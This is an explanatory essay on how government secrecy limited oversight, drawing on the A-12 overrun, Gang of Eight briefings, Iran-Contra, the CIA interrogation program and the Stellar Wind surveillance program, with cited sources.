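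The companies sent the Navy monthly cost reports. Analysts read such reports using a method called *earned value*, in which they divide the planned cost of the work finished so far by its actual cost. By late 1990 the A-12's ratio was 0.71, so each dollar spent had bought 71 cents' worth of planned work.

By July 1989, a Navy cost analyst had calculated that the contract could finish about $200 million above its ceiling if recent performance continued. Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, the program manager, used a lower figure in his reports to his superiors in November 1989 and February 1990, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

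A second warning came from the Pentagon's budget office, the Comptroller, whose staff drafted a paper in October 1989 projecting a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay (two years, according to the magazine). The Secretary of the Navy, Lawrence Garrett, and the Pentagon's head of acquisition, John Betti, disagreed with the paper, and the office withdrew it before it reached the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

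In December Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. The review's working group received strong assurances from Elberfeld and other Navy officials in January and put off looking further into cost and schedule.

Betti's deputy, Donald Yockey, wanted an independent opinion, so on March 26, 1990, he arranged for a Pentagon office that specialized in analyzing contractors' costs to see the A-12's data. Wayne Abba, who worked there, describes what followed in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026), a case study adapted from a term paper written at the time. One of his colleagues looked at the data and immediately reported that the contract was a disaster. The head of the office, Gary Christle, compared the monthly reports with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage and concluded within a day or two that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

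This warning went much higher up than the others. Christle's superior told Cheney on March 28 that costs could go "a few hundred million over ceiling", and on April 5 he put the figure at $1 billion. But Betti thought the estimate was out of line with the other data and did not present it as a serious problem. He later called Christle "very knowledgeable" but, on the A-12, "a new kid on the block". On April 13 Betti telephoned the heads of the two companies, who reassured him. Four days later he wrote to Cheney that the A-12 was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost or schedule risk, but he left out his own staff's estimate.

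The Los Angeles Times' *Admirals Punished for Not Airing Jet Program Flaws* (1990) reported the Navy inquiry's conclusion that information about the overrun never reached Cheney. According to the Inspector General, however, Cheney heard the overrun figure three weeks before he testified, although nobody explained its importance or told him that his experts disagreed with the Navy.

Gerald Cann, the Navy's top acquisition official, also heard Christle's A-12 figures at a meeting on April 18, where Christle presented them as an example of earned value analysis. Cann said he would like to know more about the technique.

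By early May the companies had told Elberfeld that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld proposed briefing Cann candidly. Rear Admiral John Calvert, who supervised the program, objected that if he brought Cann a problem without a solution, "he may give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld's briefing shrank to a two-page paper, then to one page, and then Calvert told him not to bring it at all. Elberfeld therefore stayed silent when he attended a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft. On May 31 the Navy ordered them for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies announced that they could not absorb the overrun, meet the schedule or satisfy parts of the specification.

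Congress had little chance of catching this. By October 1989 any member could ask to see A-12 data, and the law required the Pentagon to send Congress regular cost reports on the program. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Navy's estimates of the aircraft's cost and of how many it needed changed considerably between December 1989 and April 1990. The GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990) notes that planning for fewer aircraft carriers had cut the total cost but raised the projected price of each aircraft, and it recommends that Cheney periodically give Congress updated figures. Pentagon officials only partly agreed, because they believed Congress already received current data.

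### How much of the failure was due to secrecy?

Abba's office normally reviewed cost data on large contracts and often spotted problems before the military services reported them. It could not do this for the A-12 because the program was classified. The Navy sent the contractors' reports to the Office of the Secretary of Defense every quarter, but officials there kept them under special access rules. As a result, the specialists who could have interpreted the reports did not see them until March 1990. With routine access, they would probably have warned of problems in 1989, before Cheney's review began.

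Late access also made the warning easier to dismiss. Abba recalls that Navy officials found Christle's presentation "compelling" but objected that he had only just seen the data and did not know the program in detail. Betti discounted him for much the same reason. Neither objection would have made sense if Christle had been reading the reports since 1988.

The Inspector General found a smaller example at General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth. Pentagon cost analysts who visited in January 1990 had to leave their notes with the company for a security review. One set disappeared, and the company then concluded that the missing notes had contained no classified information. The procedure appeared to follow the rules, but it gave the contractor control over the notes of the officials checking its work.

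Considerable evidence also weighs against blaming secrecy. Beach concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the A-12's problems if people had operated them properly. The Navy's cost analyst and the Comptroller's staff found the overrun while working under the same secrecy rules. Elberfeld, Calvert and Betti all had access, and each could have passed on a clear warning. Government auditors stationed at both plants failed to carry out required checks, and the government overpaid the companies by $227 million. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted the Navy report's description of an "abiding cultural problem". Abba himself writes that overruns on defense programs in general often came to light too late to fix.

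The aircraft was also hard to build for reasons other than secrecy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that neither company had enough experience with the advanced composite materials that helped it evade radar. They allowed nine months to go from design to assembly, compared with the usual fourteen, and the aircraft ended up 8,000 pounds overweight. Commercial rivalry created its own form of compartmentalization. The companies were competing on another fighter program, and a Pentagon analyst told the magazine that they were reluctant to share useful technology with each other.

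Navy officials had chosen a fixed-price contract to control spending, but it made matters worse by leaving little room for unexpected costs in a project full of untested technology. It also discouraged honesty, because the companies received payments as they worked, and those payments would shrink if anyone officially forecast an overrun. Beach thought this gave the companies a reason to be optimistic, especially since defense cuts had left them short of cash.

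The contract and the technology explain the overrun. The managers' optimism best explains why Cheney misinformed Congress, since it was mainly people with access to the program who failed to pass the warnings on. Access limits contributed by excluding the office best placed to contradict those managers, and by making its head look like a newcomer when he was finally given access. The Inspector General urged Cheney to look at oversight of special access programs generally, and Beach's Navy team, according to Abba, recommended fixing any gaps in oversight that security rules had caused.

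### The F-117 and the Pentagon's reasons

The F-117 was kept much more secret than the A-12, yet it became a working stealth aircraft, so secrecy alone does not explain the A-12's failure. Congress named the A-12 in a public law in 1987, under its earlier title of Advanced Tactical Aircraft. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988, and before then journalists could only speculate about a stealth fighter, which they called the F-19.

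The wider record of secret programs is mixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secret Aircraft Programs* summarizes a study of classified aircraft that covers the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the "ill-fated" Suntan. In the 1980s, a presidential commission on defense management generally praised special access programs but noted that some were badly run. Supporters claimed that the programs finished early and under budget, while critics claimed the opposite. Maroni judged that nobody could verify either claim from unclassified information, and that higher classification did not seem to guarantee good management or encourage waste.

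The Pentagon reserves special access for programs that it thinks foreign intelligence services will try especially hard to penetrate. Officials told Congress that even a budget total could help an enemy. A sudden rise in spending on sonar or lasers, for example, might reveal where American researchers had made a breakthrough, and a rival could then redirect its research and spies. Officials accepted that tighter security might slow the exchange of ideas between programs. They also feared that giving more members of Congress access would "tempt fate".

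Maroni found the argument about budgets less convincing for programs that the public already knew to be major weapons. In 1986 the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Les Aspin and William Dickinson, went further and argued that the Pentagon could safely declassify 70 percent of the money under special access controls.

The Pentagon had strong reasons to keep the A-12's design and materials secret, but weaker reasons to keep out Christle's office. His analysts needed the monthly cost reports and did not need details of how the aircraft evaded radar. Pentagon officials generally supported separating budget data from technical secrets, and Christle was proud that his office had never been the source of a leak. The department could have given two or three of his staff access in 1988 at little risk. When Yockey later asked, it did so in a day.

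### The three counts for the A-12

Anyone who followed defense policy could know that the A-12 existed. Neither the Inspector General nor Abba says how many people were read into the program.

No source establishes how many people understood the whole program, and it may be that no one did. Elberfeld had full authority over it and access to its data, but the Inspector General found that the Navy had no reliable estimate of what finishing the contract would cost. In December 1990 the Navy estimated total development costs, including the government's own, at $8.4 billion, while a Pentagon cost group estimated them at $10.6 billion. Cheney complained that "no one can tell me exactly how much more it will cost".

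Either Cheney or the president could stop the A-12. Congress could have refused to fund it, but its members relied on Cheney's assurances, and he relied on the Navy's. Garrett and Betti could at least have delayed the production order in May. On January 5, 1991, after six hours of discussion, Cheney rejected Garrett's plea for a bailout, and the Navy canceled the contract two days later. Christle and the Navy's cost analyst had understood the overrun sooner than any of these officials but could only report it.

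## Covert action briefings limited to eight members of Congress

A covert action is a U.S. government activity meant to influence events abroad without revealing the government's role, such as secretly arming a rebel movement. Legislators will rarely hear of one in time to object unless the executive branch tells them. The president must approve each covert action and normally report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, but may restrict the report to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. They can learn about an operation before it starts, but they cannot veto it.

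### From the president's finding to the briefing

Before a covert action, the president must make a *finding* that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the finding must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and must specify whether outsiders such as foreign governments or private companies will do so. It cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute, or anything that has already happened. If there is no time to write a finding first, staff must record the president's decision immediately and produce the written finding within 48 hours. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action until there is a finding.

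Normally the president must then report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action begins. While it continues, agencies must keep the committees informed, tell them about significant failures and give them the material they request, including the legal basis for the action. Agencies must do this only as far as the protection of sensitive sources allows.

The exception applies when the president decides that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make it essential to limit access. The president may then tell only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The president can add other congressional leaders, and must give written reasons for the restriction. Within 180 days the president must either open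 the finding to all members of both committees or send the eight a new statement of reasons, which starts another 180 days. The president can renew the restriction this way indefinitely.

The president must tell the rest of the committee members that the eight have received a finding and describe it in general terms, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. In Pozen's terms, this makes the operation a shallower secret, though the president decides how much the description reveals.

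The statute also allows a president to give no advance notice, but the president must then explain why and inform the full committees "in a timely fashion". The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* interprets this to mean that a president who skips advance notice cannot limit the later notice to the eight members.

### How the rules developed

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the executive branch to report CIA covert operations to as many as eight congressional committees. After investigations in the mid-1970s documented misconduct by the intelligence agencies, the House and Senate each created an intelligence committee.

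In 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a military team to rescue Americans held hostage by Iranian militants in Tehran, but the mission failed. He had told neither committee beforehand because he feared a leak. Most members reportedly sympathized with his decision, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious. He suggested that future presidents with the same worry should tell a small group, so "that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Partly in response, Congress enacted the Gang of Eight exception later that year to ensure that some members would hear about operations that presidents were most tempted to keep from Congress entirely.

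The sponsors also expected the eight to decide when to tell the full committees about an operation, under procedures the committees would write themselves. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in either committee's rules. Members who took part said the executive branch had insisted on any procedures that did exist.

Congress rewrote the law in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair. It adopted several of the Iran-Contra investigators' recommendations, including requirements that findings be written and name the participating agencies and outsiders. The investigators also wanted Congress notified within 48 hours of a finding, but the statute still requires only "timely" notice. House and Senate negotiators took this to mean within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that standard but might claim a constitutional power to wait longer. The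 negotiators added that notice to only the eight members was for operations so sensitive or dangerous that as few people as possible should know about them. They expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge among its own officials in the same way.

In 2009 the House committee tried to take the decision away from the president by letting each committee set its own rules for restricted notice. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and the House settled for milder changes that the Senate had proposed. These became law in October 2010 and introduced the requirements for written reasons, the 180-day review and the general description for other committee members.

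### Briefings with no basis in statute

Executive officials also brief a smaller group, the "Gang of Four", made up of the two leaders of each intelligence committee. These briefings are usually oral and mostly concern intelligence collection, such as a new way of intercepting communications. Neither statute nor committee rules mention them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. The practice is older than the intelligence committees, and their leaders have generally accepted it. Bayh recalled that Carter told him about some matters without telling the full committee. Bayh and Barry Goldwater, the senior Republican, kept some of these to themselves and passed others on.

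Officials justify the practice by citing the law on ordinary intelligence activities, which requires them to inform the committees only as far as "due regard" for protecting sources and methods allows. Some critics think the briefings are unlawful because no statute provides for them. By 2023 the executive branch was also giving Gang of Eight briefings on especially sensitive activities that were not covert actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The 2010 safeguards apply only to covert actions, so informal briefings of either kind can continue without written reasons or a review after 180 days.

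### What members can do with what they hear

Representative Jane Harman complained to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that members at Gang of Eight briefings could not take notes, ask their lawyers for advice or discuss the subject with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, said that during Bush's presidency he could not bring legal counsel or subject experts to restricted briefings, which in his view left the committee unable to conduct oversight. A member who hears a complicated legal argument once, without notes, will struggle to check it against the law, and a year later may not remember it well enough to notice that the operation has changed.

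Most of these limits come from practice. The Congressional Research Service found no statute that clearly prevents committee leaders from sharing what they are told with the rest of their committee, and no statutory procedure governing whether cleared staff may have access to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded that notifying more members might not require a new law. But leaders who ignored the executive branch's conditions would probably be told less at the next briefing, because agencies largely control how much detail they give.

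Senator Howard Baker made sure the 1980 act gave Congress no power to approve or reject an operation in advance. Members who object can still protest to the president, which is the only response quick enough to stop an operation that is about to start. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee, said in 2009 that it was "nuts" for members to claim they could do nothing. He said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. But Hoekstra belonged to Bush's party, and a president who has made up his mind can ignore a complaint that nobody else will hear. Senator John Rockefeller's 2003 letter to Cheney about the surveillance program did not stop it.

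Control of the budget gives Congress more power, but it works slowly. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a contingency reserve, which it can spend without asking Congress to approve the particular operation but generally has to ask Congress to refill each year. The eight could urge the intelligence committees to refuse, and the law forbids agencies to spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. However, the eight would first have to tell their colleagues about the operation or persuade them to cut the reserve without knowing why, and a short operation would be over by then. Cutting funds is therefore a realistic threat mainly against a long, expensive operation, and only if the executive branch has no other source of money.

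### Iran and the contras, 1985 and 1986

In the summer of 1985, the Israeli government proposed selling missiles to Iran in exchange for the release of seven American hostages in Lebanon. Secretary of State George Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger repeatedly objected that this would be a straight trade of arms for hostages, contrary to public policy and arms export law. President Ronald Reagan approved the sale anyway. He signed no finding and did not notify Congress, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987). Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September, and one hostage was released.

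In December Reagan signed a finding meant to authorize a November shipment after the fact. His national security adviser, Vice Admiral John Poindexter, destroyed the document a year later because it would have been politically embarrassing. In January 1986 Reagan signed a new finding that allowed the United States to sell missiles to Iran directly. Reagan followed Poindexter's recommendation not to tell Congress.

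Reagan could have told the Gang of Eight at any point, under an exception that Congress had written for presidents worried about leaks. Two cabinet secretaries, Shultz and Weinberger, objected but lost the argument. The investigators thought the intelligence committees would probably have joined them in objecting, though nobody can know whether that would have changed Reagan's mind.

Reagan's staff were also hiding an operation in Nicaragua. In October 1984 Congress had cut off all funds for the military operations of the contras, rebels fighting the country's Sandinista government. Reagan told his staff to find a way to keep the rebels together "body and soul". He, his national security adviser and the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), a White House advisory body, secretly raised $34 million for the contras from other countries. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North of the NSC staff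 directed a private network with its own aircraft, ship and Swiss bank accounts. The network also handled the missile sales to Iran, charging Iran far more than it paid the U.S. government. North sent $3.8 million of the profit to the contras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Final Iran-Contra Report Refuses to Exonerate Reagan*.

Poindexter approved the diversion and, by his own account, deliberately did not ask Reagan. In testimony published by Brown University, he said he wanted to "insulate him from the decision" and let him deny knowledge if the story leaked. As far as he could remember, Poindexter told nobody except North until November 24, 1986, about nine months later. When the committees' counsel asked whether Reagan should have had the choice, Poindexter answered that this had not occurred to him and that he was sure Reagan would have said yes. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported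 that Reagan said he would have refused.

If Poindexter was telling the truth, he used secrecy against the one person with undoubted authority to stop him. His story was convenient for Reagan, and nobody can fully check it. According to *Chapter 27* of the independent counsel's report on the affair, North had destroyed so many records that no documentary proof could exist. North testified that he had assumed the president approved. Even so, Poindexter's critics in Congress generally seemed to believe him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Members Scold Poindexter*. The investigating committees left the question open but held Reagan responsible either way, because he had let his staff think they were carrying out his wishes.

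Other senior officials also did not know about parts of the two operations. Shultz had objected to asking foreign governments for money, so nobody told him when one of them gave $8 million. In May 1986 Poindexter told him that the Iran initiative was over, just as a delegation carrying missile parts was leaving for Tehran. That autumn Albert Hakim, a businessman in the private network, negotiated a nine-point agreement with the Iranians. It included a promise to seek the release of 17 people imprisoned in Kuwait for crimes including an attack on the U.S. embassy. Poindexter testified that Reagan had approved the agreement. Shultz testified that Reagan looked "like he had been kicked in the belly" when Shultz told him about the promise in December.

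Poindexter and North said they had kept these secrets because they feared leaks. Yet North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about his support for the contras, as did the foreign governments that paid for it. The congressional investigators concluded that the NSC staff mainly feared how Congress and the cabinet would react. Only three Republicans joined the 15 Democrats who signed this majority report, but North's admission gives its conclusion some support, because the Sandinistas already knew about the aid he was hiding from the legislators who had banned it.

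### The CIA interrogation program, 2002 to 2009

On September 17, 2001, President George W. Bush gave the CIA authority to capture and detain people who posed a serious terrorist threat. The order did not mention interrogation. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers approved ten coercive techniques for use on the agency's first detainee, Abu Zubaydah. The CIA used such techniques on at least 39 of the 119 people it is known to have held.

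A Senate committee spent years reconstructing the program from more than six million pages of CIA material. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) gives these dates for the first briefings on the techniques or the program's details:

| Who learned | When | How far the program had gone |
|---|---|---|
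| Leaders of the Senate intelligence committee | September 2002 | The CIA had already used the techniques |
| Secretaries of State and Defense | September 2003 | More than a year of coercive interrogation |
| President Bush, from the CIA | April 2006 | 38 of the 39 detainees had undergone the techniques |
| All members of the Senate committee | September 6, 2006 | 117 of the 119 detainees had entered CIA custody |

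The first briefing gave the Senate committee's leaders little control. Chairman Bob Graham asked for more information in 2002, but the CIA did not respond, and its staff noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January. Until September 2006 the agency declined to answer questions about interrogation from members other than the chairman and vice chairman. Once the full committees knew, Congress moved fairly quickly, and about a year later negotiators for the two chambers agreed to limit the CIA to the interrogation techniques in the Army's field manual. Both chambers passed the bill in February 2008, but Bush vetoed it in March.

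Bush's own knowledge is harder to establish. In 2002 the CIA thought it needed his authorization and prepared talking points that briefly described waterboarding. It removed the description after comments from the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. A lawyer for the NSC then said there would be no briefing. The Senate study does not identify who in the White House decided against it, according to Roll Call's *CIA Report Leaves Open Questions About White House Knowledge* (2014). CIA records also cannot rule out that someone else told Bush, who wrote in his 2010 memoir that he had approved the techniques himself. The study therefore shows that the CIA did not brief him on the techniques for almost four years, but it does not show that he was unaware of them.

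The evidence about the cabinet is clearer. The White House told the CIA not to brief the secretaries of state and defense on the details of the program. According to an internal CIA email from July 2003, the White House feared Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack". The CIA did not tell two secretaries of state where its detention sites were, although the political leaders of the host countries generally knew. It also told U.S. ambassadors in those countries not to discuss the program with the State Department, so they could not ask for guidance.

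In interviews in 2003, even the CIA's leaders and senior lawyers admitted that they knew little or nothing about operations at one of the agency's main sites, which the study calls COBALT. Some thought the coercive techniques were not in use there. A detainee who was partly naked and chained to a concrete floor had died at the site in November 2002, probably of hypothermia. The CIA's inspector general heard about the program only after that death, and by then the CIA had held at least 22 people.

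The CIA (2013) replied that its records did not support the charges that it had resisted oversight and deliberately misrepresented the program. It argued that the charge of misrepresentation relied heavily on a mistaken view that the interrogations had produced no intelligence. In *Minority Views*, six Republicans on the committee (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) criticized the study for interviewing none of the people involved and for underplaying the widespread fear of a second attack after September 2001. They noted that Michael Hayden, who became CIA director in 2006, had briefed every member of the two committees. A criminal investigation had made interviews difficult until August 2012, but the Republicans argued that the committee could have held them after that. The lack of interviews matters more for the study's judgments about motive than for its dates of the briefings, because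 documents alone rarely settle whether officials meant to mislead.

Officials disagreed about which notice rule applied to the interrogation program. Dennis Blair, Obama's director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that the program was not a covert action and should not have been subject to Gang of Eight limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Senate study describes it as a covert action program. The executive branch is the first to choose the label, which affects who has a right to know about a program.

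### Leaks, lives and allies

The best reason for limited notice is that a leak can get people killed. After the failed rescue in Iran, a senior Republican on the Senate committee said that telling more people increased the danger of losing lives. Panetta, who told Congress in June 2009 about the hidden counterterrorism program, also thought it could be prudent to tell some secrets only to the intelligence committees' leaders when disclosure would put lives at risk. He wanted to agree with those leaders on when to tell the full committees.

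Foreign partners may also refuse to help if they expect exposure. During the hostage crisis, Canadian diplomats in Tehran sheltered six Americans until a separate covert operation got them out of Iran. An early leak would have endangered both the Canadians and the Americans. A government considering similar help would reasonably want to know how many people in Washington would hear about it.

These are strong reasons to restrict notice briefly, such as during a rescue. They do much less to justify the four years between the first interrogation briefing and the first briefing of the full Senate committee. Some details, such as the addresses of secret prisons, may have needed protection throughout, but members did not need those addresses to judge whether waterboarding was lawful.

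It is hard to say how often Congress leaks, because the Congressional Research Service reports describe presidents' fears in detail but don't count leaks by members or compare them with leaks by the executive branch. The Iran-Contra investigators noted that the intelligence committees regularly received the most highly classified information, including on covert actions, which shows some trust in them but does not prove that they never leaked. Bayh's answer to the fear of leaks was that any member who gave away a rescue mission "would be hung up by his thumbs". A leak is also easier to trace in a smaller group.

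The Senate study of the CIA's interrogation program found that the agency's press office and senior officials shared classified information about the program with selected journalists before briefing the full intelligence committee. In 2005 a deputy director of the agency's Counterterrorism Center wrote to a colleague that they had to "get out and sell" or face cuts to their authority and budget. The committee's minority listed the finding about journalists among the study's errors. But if the email means what it appears to, some officials were willing to disclose parts of the program when they thought publicity would help, while most of the committee's members still could not get answers about it.

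### The three counts in each case

Reagan, Shultz, Weinberger and a few other officials knew of the Iranian arms sales, as did the Israeli and Iranian governments, but nobody told Congress. Far fewer people knew about the diversion to the contras. North and Poindexter certainly did, and North said that William Casey, the director of central intelligence, did too. North probably understood the two operations best, but both he and Poindexter testified that they had not known that most of the profits from the missiles would stay with the private network instead of going to the contras.

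Reagan could have ended the arms sales at any time. He could also have ended the diversion, but Poindexter said Reagan did not know about it. Shultz and Weinberger could object to the sales, and they did. Congress had already used its strongest power by cutting off money for the contras, and the NSC staff got around the cutoff by raising money elsewhere.

Within months of its start, the CIA interrogation program was known to its staff and contractors, Justice Department lawyers, some White House officials and the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee. Perhaps nobody understood all of it. In December 2003 CIA staff in one country reported the "unsettling discovery" that the agency was holding a number of people it knew very little about. The CIA director or the president could have stopped the program. The members of Congress who knew about it early could question the agency but could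 not make it answer. In 2008 Congress passed a bill restricting the techniques but could not override President Bush's veto. In January 2009 President Obama limited interrogators to the techniques in the Army field manual and barred the CIA from holding detainees except briefly.

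## The warrantless surveillance program after September 2001

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some calls and emails inside the United States without court orders. Officials later called this the President's Surveillance Program; its NSA code name was Stellar Wind. The White House decided who could know about the program, and until May 2003 it allowed no more than three Justice Department officials outside the FBI to know. It then let in a few more lawyers, who found serious flaws in the legal case for the program, and by spring 2004 Bush had changed the program.

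In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to investigate the program. They held about 200 interviews (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). Several central figures declined to be interviewed or did not reply, so much of what is known about the White House's side comes from the notes of officials who disagreed with it. The government at first published only a short summary. It released a censored version of the full report in April 2015, after the New York Times sued, according to the Associated Press' *US releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report* (2015).

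### What the NSA collected

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before conducting foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. The NSA bypassed that court under Stellar Wind. It intercepted the content of international calls and emails when it linked a phone number or address to terrorism. It also collected *metadata* (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. Analysts entered a suspect's number and traced its contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. In August 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see about one in four million of the phone records it held. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) divides the collection into three "baskets": content, phone metadata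 and email metadata.

Each presidential authorization lasted roughly 30 to 60 days, and Bush had signed 43 by December 2006. Steven Bradbury, a senior Justice Department lawyer, said the periods were short mainly so that the program's value would be reviewed often. For each renewal, CIA analysts (and later an interagency center) wrote a memo on the current terrorist threat. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph recommending that Bush authorize the surveillance. He recalled first getting the paragraph's text from either Alberto Gonzales or David Addington, both White House lawyers. The CIA's top lawyer sometimes asked for more threat information when a draft made a weak case, and no CIA director ever withheld his signature.

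The memos did not routinely assess whether the program had helped against earlier threats. The renewals were therefore much more a test of whether terrorists were still dangerous, which was not in dispute, than of whether the surveillance worked.

### Who controlled the list

Shortly after the attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, replied that existing law did not allow it. After further meetings, Cheney told him to work out a solution with David Addington, then Cheney's lawyer and later his chief of staff. According to Hayden, Addington drafted the first authorization, and no NSA employee other than Hayden took part, not even the agency's general counsel. The text allowed the NSA to intercept purely domestic communications. Hayden did not realize this until Addington mentioned it when they discussed the renewal, and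 Hayden said the NSA would not do it.

Hayden could approve access for operational staff at the NSA, the FBI and the CIA. For members of Congress, judges and the NSA's own inspector general, he needed permission from the White House. He could thus add people to run the program more easily than people to judge it. The reports give these dates for some of the main admissions:

| When | Who learned of the program |
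|---|---|
| October 4, 2001 | Attorney General John Ashcroft and the NSA's general counsel |
| October 25, 2001 | The two leaders of each congressional intelligence committee |
| January 31, 2002 | Royce Lamberth, presiding judge of the FISA court |
| May 17, 2002 | Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, his successor |
| August 2002 | The NSA's inspector general |
| November 17, 2003 | Jack Goldsmith, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
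| Mid-2004 | The first Justice Department lawyers responsible for terrorism prosecutions |
| January 2006 | The other judges of the FISA court |

The NSA's general counsel said that Bush would not allow the agency's inspector general to learn of the program before August 2002. Hayden recalled having to "make a case" for telling him. Ashcroft asked the White House for permission to tell his deputy, Larry Thompson, who was by law one of only two Justice Department officials who could approve applications to the FISA court. Thompson left in August 2003 without learning of the program.

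James Baker, whose office prepared those applications, got access only after he noticed "strange, unattributed" language that hinted at a hidden program. He worried about his duty to be candid with the court, since leads from Stellar Wind were being used in applications. When officials briefed Judge Lamberth, Ashcroft stressed that they were not asking the court to approve the program.

Judge Kollar-Kotelly had questions about the president's authority, so the Justice Department prepared a letter for her. In it, Yoo (2002), the department lawyer who had written the legal opinions on the program, said that "The President would order warrantless surveillance", although Bush had ordered it seven months earlier. The judge could read the letter at the White House but not keep it, and she later described it as a broad overview that did not analyze the program's specifics.

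Kollar-Kotelly told the department to remove information derived from Stellar Wind from its applications and to warn her when this weakened a case. She then had to handle the affected applications herself, because the White House refused to let other judges know about the program. Baker, the only person in his office who knew about it, had to ask colleagues to change their applications without telling them why. He told them they did not have to sign anything they were uncomfortable with, and had to reassign some cases.

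### John Yoo's opinions

The Office of Legal Counsel tells the executive branch what the law allows. Until he left in May 2003, John Yoo, one of its deputies, was the only person there whom the White House allowed to know about the program. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, never learned of it. Yoo wrote about a hypothetical surveillance program in September 2001, but did not finish his first opinion on the real one until November 2, four weeks after it began. By then Ashcroft had certified the program as legal, on the day he learned of it. The law did not require his certification, but Gonzales, then White House counsel, thought it would reassure the NSA and be useful if Congress or an inspector general later investigated.

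Yoo conceded that the program was "in tension with FISA", which by its terms is the only lawful route for this kind of surveillance. He argued that reading the statute that way would unconstitutionally restrict the president's power as commander in chief. In his view, Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to limit national security surveillance, so the statute merely gave officials a legally safe way to proceed. He also thought the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, allowed the interception of messages crossing the border, much as it allows searches of travelers.

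Other lawyers in the office normally review an opinion before it goes out. Yoo acknowledged in his opinion that it had not gone through the usual process, because the subject was so sensitive and time was short. Lack of time was a fair excuse in November 2001 but a poor one in October 2002, when Yoo repeated the same basic analysis in another opinion that still nobody else in his office could read.

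An ordinary review might have caught an omission in Yoo's opinions, which did not mention that FISA allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. That provision suggests Congress had considered wartime surveillance and chosen to limit it, which weakens the claim that the statute did not expressly cover war.

### What Senator Rockefeller could do

The members of Congress briefed in October 2001 were the usual Gang of Four. John Rockefeller joined that group in 2003 as the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. On July 17, after a briefing, he wrote Cheney a letter by hand. He said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that the security rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer, so he felt unable to evaluate the activities fully, much less endorse them. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure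 offices as a record of his concerns.

The surveillance continued. Rockefeller could not show the letter to other senators, and he did not publish it until December 2005, after the press had exposed the program. Hayden later told the five inspectors general that nobody at the congressional briefings had suggested stopping the program. He and other NSA officials had given 49 such briefings by January 2007, and he said the briefings lasted as long as members had questions. His recollection is compatible with Rockefeller's letter, because Rockefeller did not ask Cheney to stop anything. But the letter shows that a member's failure to demand an end to the program was weak evidence of approval.

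### The Justice Department dispute of 2003 and 2004

When Yoo left, the White House chose another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to replace him as Ashcroft's adviser on the program. Philbin noticed the missing wartime provision. In August 2003, a month after Rockefeller's letter, he told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems but that its conclusions were probably right. He advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while he drafted a new opinion.

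Philbin pressed for access for Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October. Addington made Philbin justify the request and gave Goldsmith access six weeks after he had started the job. Goldsmith agreed that Yoo's analysis was flawed. On December 18 he asked Addington and Gonzales to give access to James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, because he wanted help making his case. He wrote in his notes that they "bristle[d]". They relented in late January. The inspectors general's report dates Comey's briefing to March 12, 2004. The blog emptywheel questions that date, which is almost certainly wrong, since the report also describes Comey discussing the program's legal problems with FBI director Robert Mueller on March 1.

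On March 4 Ashcroft agreed with Comey about the problems, and a few hours later he fell seriously ill. Comey took over his powers. The current authorization was due to expire on March 11, and Gonzales asked for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions covered the program. The lawyers compared the opinions with what the NSA was doing and concluded that Yoo had failed to describe some of it, so they could not rely on his opinions to defend that part of the program.

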